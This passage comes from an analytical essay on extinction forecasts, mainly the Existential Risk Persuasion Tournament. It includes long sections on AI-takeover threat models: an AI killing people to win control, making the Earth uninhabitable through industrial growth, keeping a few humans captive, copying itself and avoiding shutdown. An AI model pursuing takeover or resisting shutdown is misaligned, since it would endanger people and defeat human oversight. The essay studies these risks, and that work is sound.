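| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | Yes, unless the AI protects them |
| Killing as a goal | 8% | 4% | Yes, if the AI can find them |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected share of people killed across all cases to about half.

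Greenblatt defines his terms differently from the XPT. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes their minds so drastically, without their consent, that they become very different people. Extinction means that everyone is dead in this broader sense within 300 years of the takeover. An AI that rewired everyone's brains to approve of it would cause extinction by his definition without reducing the population. He thinks such outcomes are unlikely, so the time limit matters more. If humanity died out in 2250, that would count towards his 25%, but not towards a fall below 5,000 by 2100.

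### Killing to win or keep control

An AI would have most reason to kill people while they could still stop it. Greenblatt therefore expects more deaths from a weaker AI, which would have more trouble securing victory without killing its opponents. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. If many rogue AI systems existed in different situations, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from something like a pandemic.

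In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt compares a takeover to human coups, which often kill surprisingly few people because bloodshed would make them harder to carry out. Others replied that coup leaders want people to rule and countries to trade with, while an AI might want neither. This is a good objection, but it depends on timing. An AI that still relied on human workers would harm itself by killing them, and it might gain little from killing them once it had replaced them. Greenblatt points out that in *AI 2027* the AI has effectively won before it kills most people, so the killing hardly improves its chances.

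He also asks whether killing 90% of people would help an AI more than killing 30%. An AI would seem to gain even less by killing the last few hundred thousand. Herders in the Sahara couldn't threaten it the way governments, armies and engineers could. Several XPT teams argued that an AI would leave isolated villagers alone because they posed no threat, and this seems right for killing meant to remove threats.

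In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a reason an AI might kill everyone. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, and he thinks it would be easier for the first to kill them than to watch them forever. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using a negligible share of its resources. Isolated villagers would need even less watching, since they couldn't build a rival without mines, power stations and chip factories.

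An engineered disease meant for dangerous people might also reach harmless ones, but nuclear weapons would be a poor way to kill everyone. One commenter worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking a launch order. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. That guess looks too low if the worst famine models are right, but even in those models there would be enough food for more than a billion people.

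### Destroying the habitat

Isolated people would be in much more danger from an AI that set out to expand its industry. AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about AI risk, argues in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a response to the XPT teams, that a superintelligence in control of the world could do this far faster than people have. It might cover the land with data centres and power stations, capture all the Sun's energy, or take the planet apart for materials. Forest peoples would die as their surroundings changed, even if the AI never thought about them.

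Waste heat shows how quickly this could happen. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Suppose that industry releases *P* watts from a source such as nuclear fusion, and that the Earth absorbs *S* watts of sunlight. In the simplest model, the average surface temperature in kelvin is

temperature = 288 × (1 + *P*/*S*)^(1/4).

The 288 is roughly today's average (15°C), and *S* is about 122,000 terawatts. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts.

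| Doublings of energy use | Compared with today | Average warming |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 times | 1.5°C |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 11°C |
| 12 | about 4,100 times | 39°C |
| 13 | about 8,200 times | 68°C |

In this model, just five doublings would turn 1.5°C of warming into a climate that would kill people in the Amazon, in the Sahara and on every tropical island. The real warming would probably be greater, because hotter air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. But enough of them would cover the forests and fields that people depend on.

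Whether this would happen by 2100 depends on how fast the AI's industry grew. To double twelve times between 2030 and 2100, it would have to double about every six years. At the world economy's recent pace of growth, twelve doublings would take at least 240 years. If the industry doubled every year, as many people who worry about AI takeover think possible, they would take twelve years.

The XPT teams' argument fails here because the AI wouldn't need a motive to kill anyone. One team thought an AI would spare remote villagers as people spare raccoons, but raccoons do well in towns, while many other animals that posed no threat to people died out when they lost their habitat. Many uncontacted peoples are in the same danger from logging companies that want only the timber.

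Greenblatt suggests that an AI could build shelters and pause its expansion while it moved people into them. It could find city dwellers easily, but the Sentinelese and the most isolated groups in the Amazon would be among the last it reached. The isolation that makes these groups the most likely to escape a pandemic might therefore reduce their chances of being rescued below everyone else's.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

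Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth kills everyone at only 15%, because he thinks an AI could avoid this with very little sacrifice. Keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. Preserving the Earth would delay it longer, probably by less than a year according to his later estimate, but the AI would still lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use.

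Because the universe is expanding, a delay puts some distant galaxies out of reach. Toby Ord has estimated that each year of waiting loses about one part in five billion of the galaxies we could ever reach. At that rate, a month would lose one part in 60 billion, and even three years would lose less than a billionth.

An AI wouldn't necessarily leave us the sunlight we need just because it would be giving up very little. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Trade might not save us either, because an AI might produce more with our sunlight than we could offer in exchange for it.

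Yudkowsky was answering people who thought the solar system was large enough that even an uncaring AI would be safe. Greenblatt agrees with him that its size would not protect us, and expects that an AI with full power and no motive to spare anyone would kill us all. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI that wanted to keep us alive could do so with very little energy. Each human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

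Some people hope for an AI with modest ambitions that would use a little energy and then stop. Yudkowsky replies that if such an AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel, its maker would count it as a failure and build another. Greenblatt similarly argues that if several AI systems had some power, rapid growth would follow as long as one wanted it and the others didn't prevent it.

### Would an AI care even a little?

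Soares's post is about an AI that is completely indifferent to life. It would use living things as fuel, and they would freeze anyway if it enclosed the Sun to collect all its energy. From memory, he puts the energy from burning a square metre of living matter at about ten times the sunlight that falls on it in a day. If that is right, burning the whole living world would give the AI about ten days' worth of sunlight. He also argues that making an AI care about us even a tiny amount, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of aligning AI with human values, though he doesn't defend this claim in detail.

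Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance at "more like a 50% than a 99%". He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they doubt exist. Christiano expects AI systems to have similarly messy preferences, and can't see how anyone could be confident that none would favour the people who made them.

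Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is a conflict between AI systems. Taking a few extra days to spare people would barely set back AI systems as a group, but it could make one of them lose the war. Greenblatt also considers this possible. He adds that an AI might be too impatient to spare people, or might care slightly about them but never act on it, much as organisations seldom handle their smallest priorities well.

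Soares answered that he had only meant to explain why a totally indifferent AI would kill us, and that he hadn't thought much about the rest. He expected any conflict to be short because a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. He thought an AI was moderately likely to care about something like humans, but said it might then build its own improved version of us, which he would still count as killing us. Another commenter objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so it matters whether the warning is literally true.

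Neither side has much evidence. Christiano's examples all come from humans, whose concern for others evolved in social groups, and an AI produced by a different process may not share it. But companies train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so some concern for people may well carry over. Nobody can yet test whether that concern would last in a system far more capable than any that exists.

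A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly with being willing to give up a small share of one's resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. By Ord's figures, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and an AI would lose about four of them by delaying a year. Someone who cared only slightly about the Earth might prefer the four galaxies. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however much that was. He argued that people often care in this way, and that few would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

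Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would care this much of its own accord at about 35%. He relies more on trade, and gives a 75% chance that an AI open to such deals would find it worthwhile to keep people alive. Aliens that the AI met later might offer it something in return for our survival. He also includes acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each do what the other wants because they can predict each other's reasoning. If the two chances were independent, there would be an 84% chance that an AI had at least one of these motives, but he accepts that they are linked.

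The argument from trade is the weaker of the two, since nobody knows whether such aliens exist or what they would accept in trade. They might be satisfied with stored scans of our brains, which would leave nobody alive in the ordinary sense. One reader put the total chance that an AI would care at no more than 10% to 15%. Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity from roughly 25% to 35%. He also raised his estimate for something like extinction, apparently from the same cause, from 15% to 25%.

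Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that an AI would have to care about humans in exactly the right way. A person who wants to preserve nature might still want to get rid of parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit them to suit its other preferences, digitise them, or fulfil their cruel wishes along with their kind ones. They don't predict any of these outcomes. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they still think it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone, but say that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty.

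Their examples make a good case that an AI could care about us a little and still ruin our future. They are much weaker evidence that the population would fall below 5,000, because in several of them many people would still be alive.

### Killing as a goal

An AI might also want people dead. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of killing everyone. Training could leave an AI with preferences specifically about humans, and it might satisfy some of these by killing or altering us. He thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably end up with less specific ones. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them.

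A critic who responded to Greenblatt in 2026 thinks his estimates assume too rational an AI. The critic argues that when current systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a confused or deliberately malicious persona. An AI in that state might try to kill everyone even if this badly damaged its own interests, so it wouldn't matter how little it would lose by sparing us. This is a fair reason to distrust precise calculations about galaxies, though an erratic AI might also be worse at carrying out a plan that takes years.

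Being harmless would not protect isolated people from an AI with this goal. They would survive only if the AI couldn't find them or lacked one of the four capabilities that RAND's researchers thought it would need.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

The same critic expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. People who saw the oceans beginning to boil would fight back, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. An army may protect civilians from a massacre until it is beaten, and hospitals can keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed. So an AI would kill about half of humanity only if its abilities and intentions fell within a narrow range. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

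| Outcome of superintelligence | Critic's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept alive as if in a zoo | 29% |
| More than 1% but less than 99% of people die | 8% |
| Less than 1% of people die | 63% |

These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, the critic expects about 89% of people to die on average. That number follows if the first two rows contain all the takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second. Under those assumptions, 78% of takeovers would end in extinction or captivity, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 25% for extinction alone.

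The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers share a single crash, while people are spread over a whole planet. An attack could destroy every large city and miss most villages. The critic's three outcomes also omit a world where more than 99% of people have died and the rest are free. Such a world could have anywhere from one survivor to 83 million, a range that includes the 5,000 threshold.

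A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?*, apparently Greenblatt, took that range more seriously. He first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. These figures imply that about one takeover in six would leave some survivors, but fewer than 83 million. He later cut the 50% to about 20%. His estimates don't show how often fewer than 5,000 people would survive.

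If the critic is right, AI is much more likely to leave no free people at all than to leave just under 5,000. To leave that many, it would have to kill nearly everyone and then stop. If it was killing people to end their resistance, it would have little reason to spare the last few thousand. If its factories had made the planet too hot for everyone else, further growth would probably kill the survivors too. A famine or an epidemic can end on its own and leave survivors, but industrial growth or deliberate extermination would continue unless something stopped it.

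### People kept alive under AI control

The main exception is a population that an AI chose to keep. If it kept fewer than 5,000 people, humanity would count as extinct under the XPT's definition, even if they were all healthy.

The number of survivors would depend on why the AI kept people alive. If it respected the wishes of the people already alive, it might try to save all eight billion. Greenblatt thinks the AI would lose almost nothing by supporting them later, even if it gave them a whole star, compared with what it would lose from the initial delay to save them. But building shelters for billions of people would take longer than building them for a few thousand, so an impatient AI, or one at war with another, might stop before it had saved everyone.

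An AI that only wanted the human species to survive would need to keep very few people alive. Many zoo breeding programmes aim to keep 90% of an animal's genetic diversity for 100 years, which is about four human generations. A breeding population of about 20 would be enough for that, or about 60 people in total if a third of them had children. Soares also mentions that an AI might sell our stored brain states to aliens who put us in a zoo. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI is very unlikely to value us as historical relics, and that it would be horrible if it did.

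It is less clear whether digital people should count as part of the population. Greenblatt doesn't consider it death if an AI copies someone's brain into a computer, provided the person agrees to it or would be content with it after reflection. By his definition, everyone could move into computers without anyone dying, though the human population in the ordinary sense would fall to zero.

An AI that held people captive could keep their population below 5,000 for centuries, without letting it die out or recover, by deciding how many children they had. The population's size would then no longer depend on harvests, disease or luck.

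## What forecasters have estimated, and how to check their numbers

The XPT's participants estimated the probability of most of these disasters, and the table gives their median (middle) forecasts for 2100. Hadshar reports most of these figures, and the experts' figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

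| Cause | Who forecast | Catastrophe by 2100 | Below 5,000 people by 2100 | Below 5,000 as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens (later survey) | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens (later survey) | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
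| Other natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The two pathogen rows come from the survey the institute ran after the tournament. The institute asked about all causes as a separate question, so we can compare that answer with the sum of the individual causes. For catastrophe, the superforecasters' estimates for individual causes add up to about 8%, close to their overall estimate of 9%. For a fall below 5,000 people, they add up to only 0.47%, less than half of the overall 1%. The superforecasters may have been thinking of causes that aren't in the table, such as climate change or some future technology. Medians also don't have to add up, even if each forecaster's own estimates do.

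These figures are easy to mix up. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, recalled the forecasts of extinction from AI as 6% and 1%, but those are the figures for extinction from all causes.

### From a catastrophe to fewer than 5,000 people

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the population can fall below 5,000 only after a catastrophe. Dividing one forecast by the other then gives the chance that a catastrophe goes that far:

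chance of a fall below 5,000, given a catastrophe = chance of a fall below 5,000 / chance of a catastrophe.

Taken at face value, the superforecasters' medians imply that between one in five and one in six AI catastrophes would leave fewer than 5,000 people. The figure is one in 54 for nuclear catastrophes, one in 80 for engineered pandemics and one in 550 for natural pandemics. AI should have the highest share, because an AI system could search for survivors or make the whole planet uninhabitable.

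Superforecasters think a natural disease is far less likely to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive than to kill 10% of humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten, they gave a 4% chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They gave a 1% chance of one that kills more than 10%, and about a 0.002% chance, 550 times lower, of one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people.

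The ratios are a rough guide, because a ratio of two medians may not match what any forecaster believes. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the chance of a fall below 5,000 people at 0.5%, 0.004% and 0.2%. The medians are 4% and 0.2%, so their ratio is 5%, but the forecasters' own ratios are 50%, 0.1% and 2%. Forecasters may also have included slow declines that never count as catastrophes in their estimates of a fall below 5,000. The ratio would then overstate the chance that a catastrophe leads to such a fall.

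The nuclear ratio looks too high for today's weapons. Luke Oman put the chance that a 150 Tg nuclear winter would cause extinction at no more than 1 in 10,000, and most wars that killed 10% of humanity would produce much less soot. The superforecasters' 2% is at least 185 times his estimate. Future arsenals or other weapons used in the same war might explain some of the gap, and a forecast for 2100 should include them.

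Superforecasters also rated nuclear weapons 7.4 times as likely as engineered pathogens to bring the population below 5,000. This order may well be wrong, because mirror bacteria could reach people a nuclear war would not. Scientists published their warning about these bacteria two years after the tournament, so participants couldn't have considered it. Williams reports that the biorisk experts' combined estimate for engineered and natural pathogens was 84 times the superforecasters'.

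### Can anyone judge a chance of one in 10,000?

People have little practice with such small probabilities, and a question's wording can greatly change their answers. The institute also surveyed college graduates, and their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages.

Nobody knows how much this affects the tournament's own figures, which participants gave as percentages. An employee of the institute, replying to readers in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect for experts and superforecasters. Experts had mostly formed their views already, the employee reasoned, and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even if the effect were only a thousandfold, it would change the results completely. Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of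 very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

Readers can at least check whether forecasters' answers are consistent with each other. Williams reports that the tournament also asked for the year in which humans would die out. The median answer was 15,000 among superforecasters and 6261 among experts. If the yearly risk stayed at the level implied by their forecasts for 2100, extinction would become more likely than not by about the year 7400 on the superforecasters' figures and 2900 on the experts'. Both groups therefore seem to expect the danger to decrease after this century. Some forecasters debated whether we live in a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period that will end if humanity gets through it. The two groups' answers are roughly consistent if they believed that we do. However, the college graduates' median answer was 2500, which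 suggests that some people pick a date because it sounds far away.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are a bad fit for this subject because they depend on quick feedback about accuracy. The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, under which someone who predicted that superforecasters would give AI a 0.4% chance of causing extinction would have scored better than someone who predicted 5%, whatever either of them believed.

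The method should work if people have to look at the same evidence to predict what careful people will conclude. But they can also score well by knowing the other participants' prejudices. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and as Hadshar notes, they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. There is some evidence that people who score well also make better short-term forecasts, but none yet that they make better forecasts about 2100.

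People who scored well gave lower estimates of the risk. The median chance that AI would bring the population below 5,000 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all the AI experts. The share of AI catastrophes that would bring the population this low was also smaller, at 5% for the top superforecasters and 8% for the top experts. These subgroups contain only 16 and 5 people, but their estimates suggest that one shouldn't rely on the finding that this share is about a fifth.

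### Why the two groups didn't converge

After four months of argument, AI experts still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing all the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for evidence that supported their existing views and faced little risk of embarrassment from being proved wrong. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

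One participant said that written comments were too slow for such complicated disagreements. Another had about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for a reply. According to one reader's account of the tournament's report, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

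Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who thought the tournament had too many questions, also doubted that the experts knew much about AI. Astral Codex Ten quotes his impression that he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and that none of them had substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought that the organisers had chosen people with a respectable publication on some catastrophic risk, and that their forecasts might not be much better than guesses. He was just as critical of his fellow superforecasters, many of whom dismissed recent progress in AI as hype.

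McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, and its 32 AI experts included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. If he was right about the other experts, the group's 3% deserves less weight. The superforecasters' 0.38% also deserves less weight, because people who thought AI was mostly hype had little reason to consider what a powerful system might do.

The institute then tested whether more time would help. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, which the organisers defined as extinction, or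 a collapse that kept either the population under one million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

By then each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

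Evidence that arrives by 2030 isn't expected to resolve much of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for short-term questions whose answers would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, they expected the answer to close the gap by only 1.2 points. This is partly because the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. According to Karger, they gave it about a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

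### How far apart the answers were

Forecasts also varied hugely within each group, which the medians don't show. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, analysed the individual forecasts and found that some people had answered exactly zero. The table converts his yearly figures back into chances of a fall below 5,000 people by 2100. It combines experts and superforecasters, and leaves the zeros out of the last three columns. One forecaster in 20 gave a chance below the low answer, and one in 20 gave a chance above the high answer.

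| Cause | Answered exactly zero | Low answer | Median | High answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 5 of 157 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 49% |
| AI | 7 of 163 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 37% |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 of 161 | 1 in 140,000 | 0.1% | 4% |
| Natural causes except pathogens | 9 of 159 | 1 in 7 million | 0.005% | 1% |

Superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros. Grilo calls a zero unreasonable, since no one can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. A person who really believed the chance was zero could never change their mind, whatever the evidence. Grilo assumes that these people meant an extremely small number, and they may have been rounding.

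The answers are so far apart that the result depends heavily on how they are averaged. For AI, the ordinary mean of the yearly risks is 22 times the geometric mean, which gives the few highest answers less influence. Whose estimate you believe matters even more. Grilo's own estimate of the chance that nuclear war causes extinction is about six in a trillion per year, over two million times lower than the participants' median. That estimate is far too confident, because nobody knows what arsenals countries will have in 2050.

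People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear weapons. Since the evidence for each risk is different, this pattern suggests that many forecasts partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

### How the AI forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

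| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This supports McCluskey's complaint that his colleagues underrated AI, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about clean technology. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk.

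The surprises in AI should still raise the superforecasters' estimate somewhat. In the survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When they had to assume that AI able to replace all human labour would exist by 2070, the figure rose to 1%. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. So even if superforecasters had been certain that such AI was coming, their estimate would have remained well below the experts'. Most of the disagreement between the two groups was about what powerful AI would do, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

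When the institute followed up with a few of its forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most didn't want to change their answers. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have agreed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

### Comparing estimates of different outcomes

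Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of 20,000, but few measure the same thing. This table uses the figures and definitions that Hadshar collected. The Metaculus figure dates from about 2023. Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated the risk from AI systems that seek power. Sandberg and Bostrom ran the 2008 survey of participants at a conference in Oxford.

| Source | Outcome | By | Probability |
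|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.0005% |
| XPT superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Metaculus | More than 95% of people lost | 2100 | 1.9% |
| XPT AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Human extinction | 2100 | 5% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% |

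Hadshar also lists a figure of about 14% from Carlsmith beside the XPT's forecasts of catastrophe, but that figure is for the chance that AI systems seek power in ways that cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. Covid-19 cost the world several times that much and killed well under 1% of people.

Ord also gives 0.1% for nuclear war, 3.3% for engineered pandemics and about 17%, or one in six, for all causes together. These figures include futures in which many people survive, so they should be higher than forecasts of a fall below 5,000. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 330 times the superforecasters', but his figure for nuclear war is only a third higher than theirs. The XPT's nuclear experts gave 0.55% for a fall below 5,000 caused by nuclear war, which is more than five times Ord's figure for a broader outcome. Different definitions can't explain that gap, so the experts must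 have disagreed with Ord about how dangerous nuclear war is.

### One conversion, step by step

Ord's 10% estimate for AI is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. To see how much of the gap is real disagreement, one can convert Ord's estimate into a forecast of the outcome used in the XPT.

1. *Write down what the number covers.* Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over about 100 years, to 2120. The XPT asked about a population below 5,000 by the end of 2100.

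2. *Adjust the dates.* If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over 100 years means a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105%. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2100 is 78 years, which gives 1 − 0.9^(78/100), or 7.9%. A constant risk is a crude assumption for a new technology, but the answer can't be higher than 10%.

3. *Adjust the outcome.* This requires the share of such catastrophes that would leave fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Ord doesn't supply one, so it has to come from elsewhere. Greenblatt's 25% chance that an AI takeover kills everyone is a reasonable starting point, though it allows 300 years for the deaths. Multiplying 7.9% by 25% gives about 2%.

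4. *Try other values for the weakest step.* If the share were 10%, the result would be 0.8%. With the 78% implied by the figures of Greenblatt's critic, it would be about 6%.

5. *Compare again.* A converted estimate of 2% is about five times the superforecasters' figure and lower than the AI experts' 3%.

Most of the apparent gap between Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates could therefore come from their different definitions. The remaining factor of five depends almost entirely on the third step, for which there is very little evidence.

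A similar calculation works for Metaculus, whose forecast already uses the right date. Its 1.9% is consistent with the superforecasters' 0.38% if one in five AI disasters that killed 95% of people eventually left fewer than 5,000. The 415 million initial survivors would have to halve in number more than 16 times to fall below 5,000.
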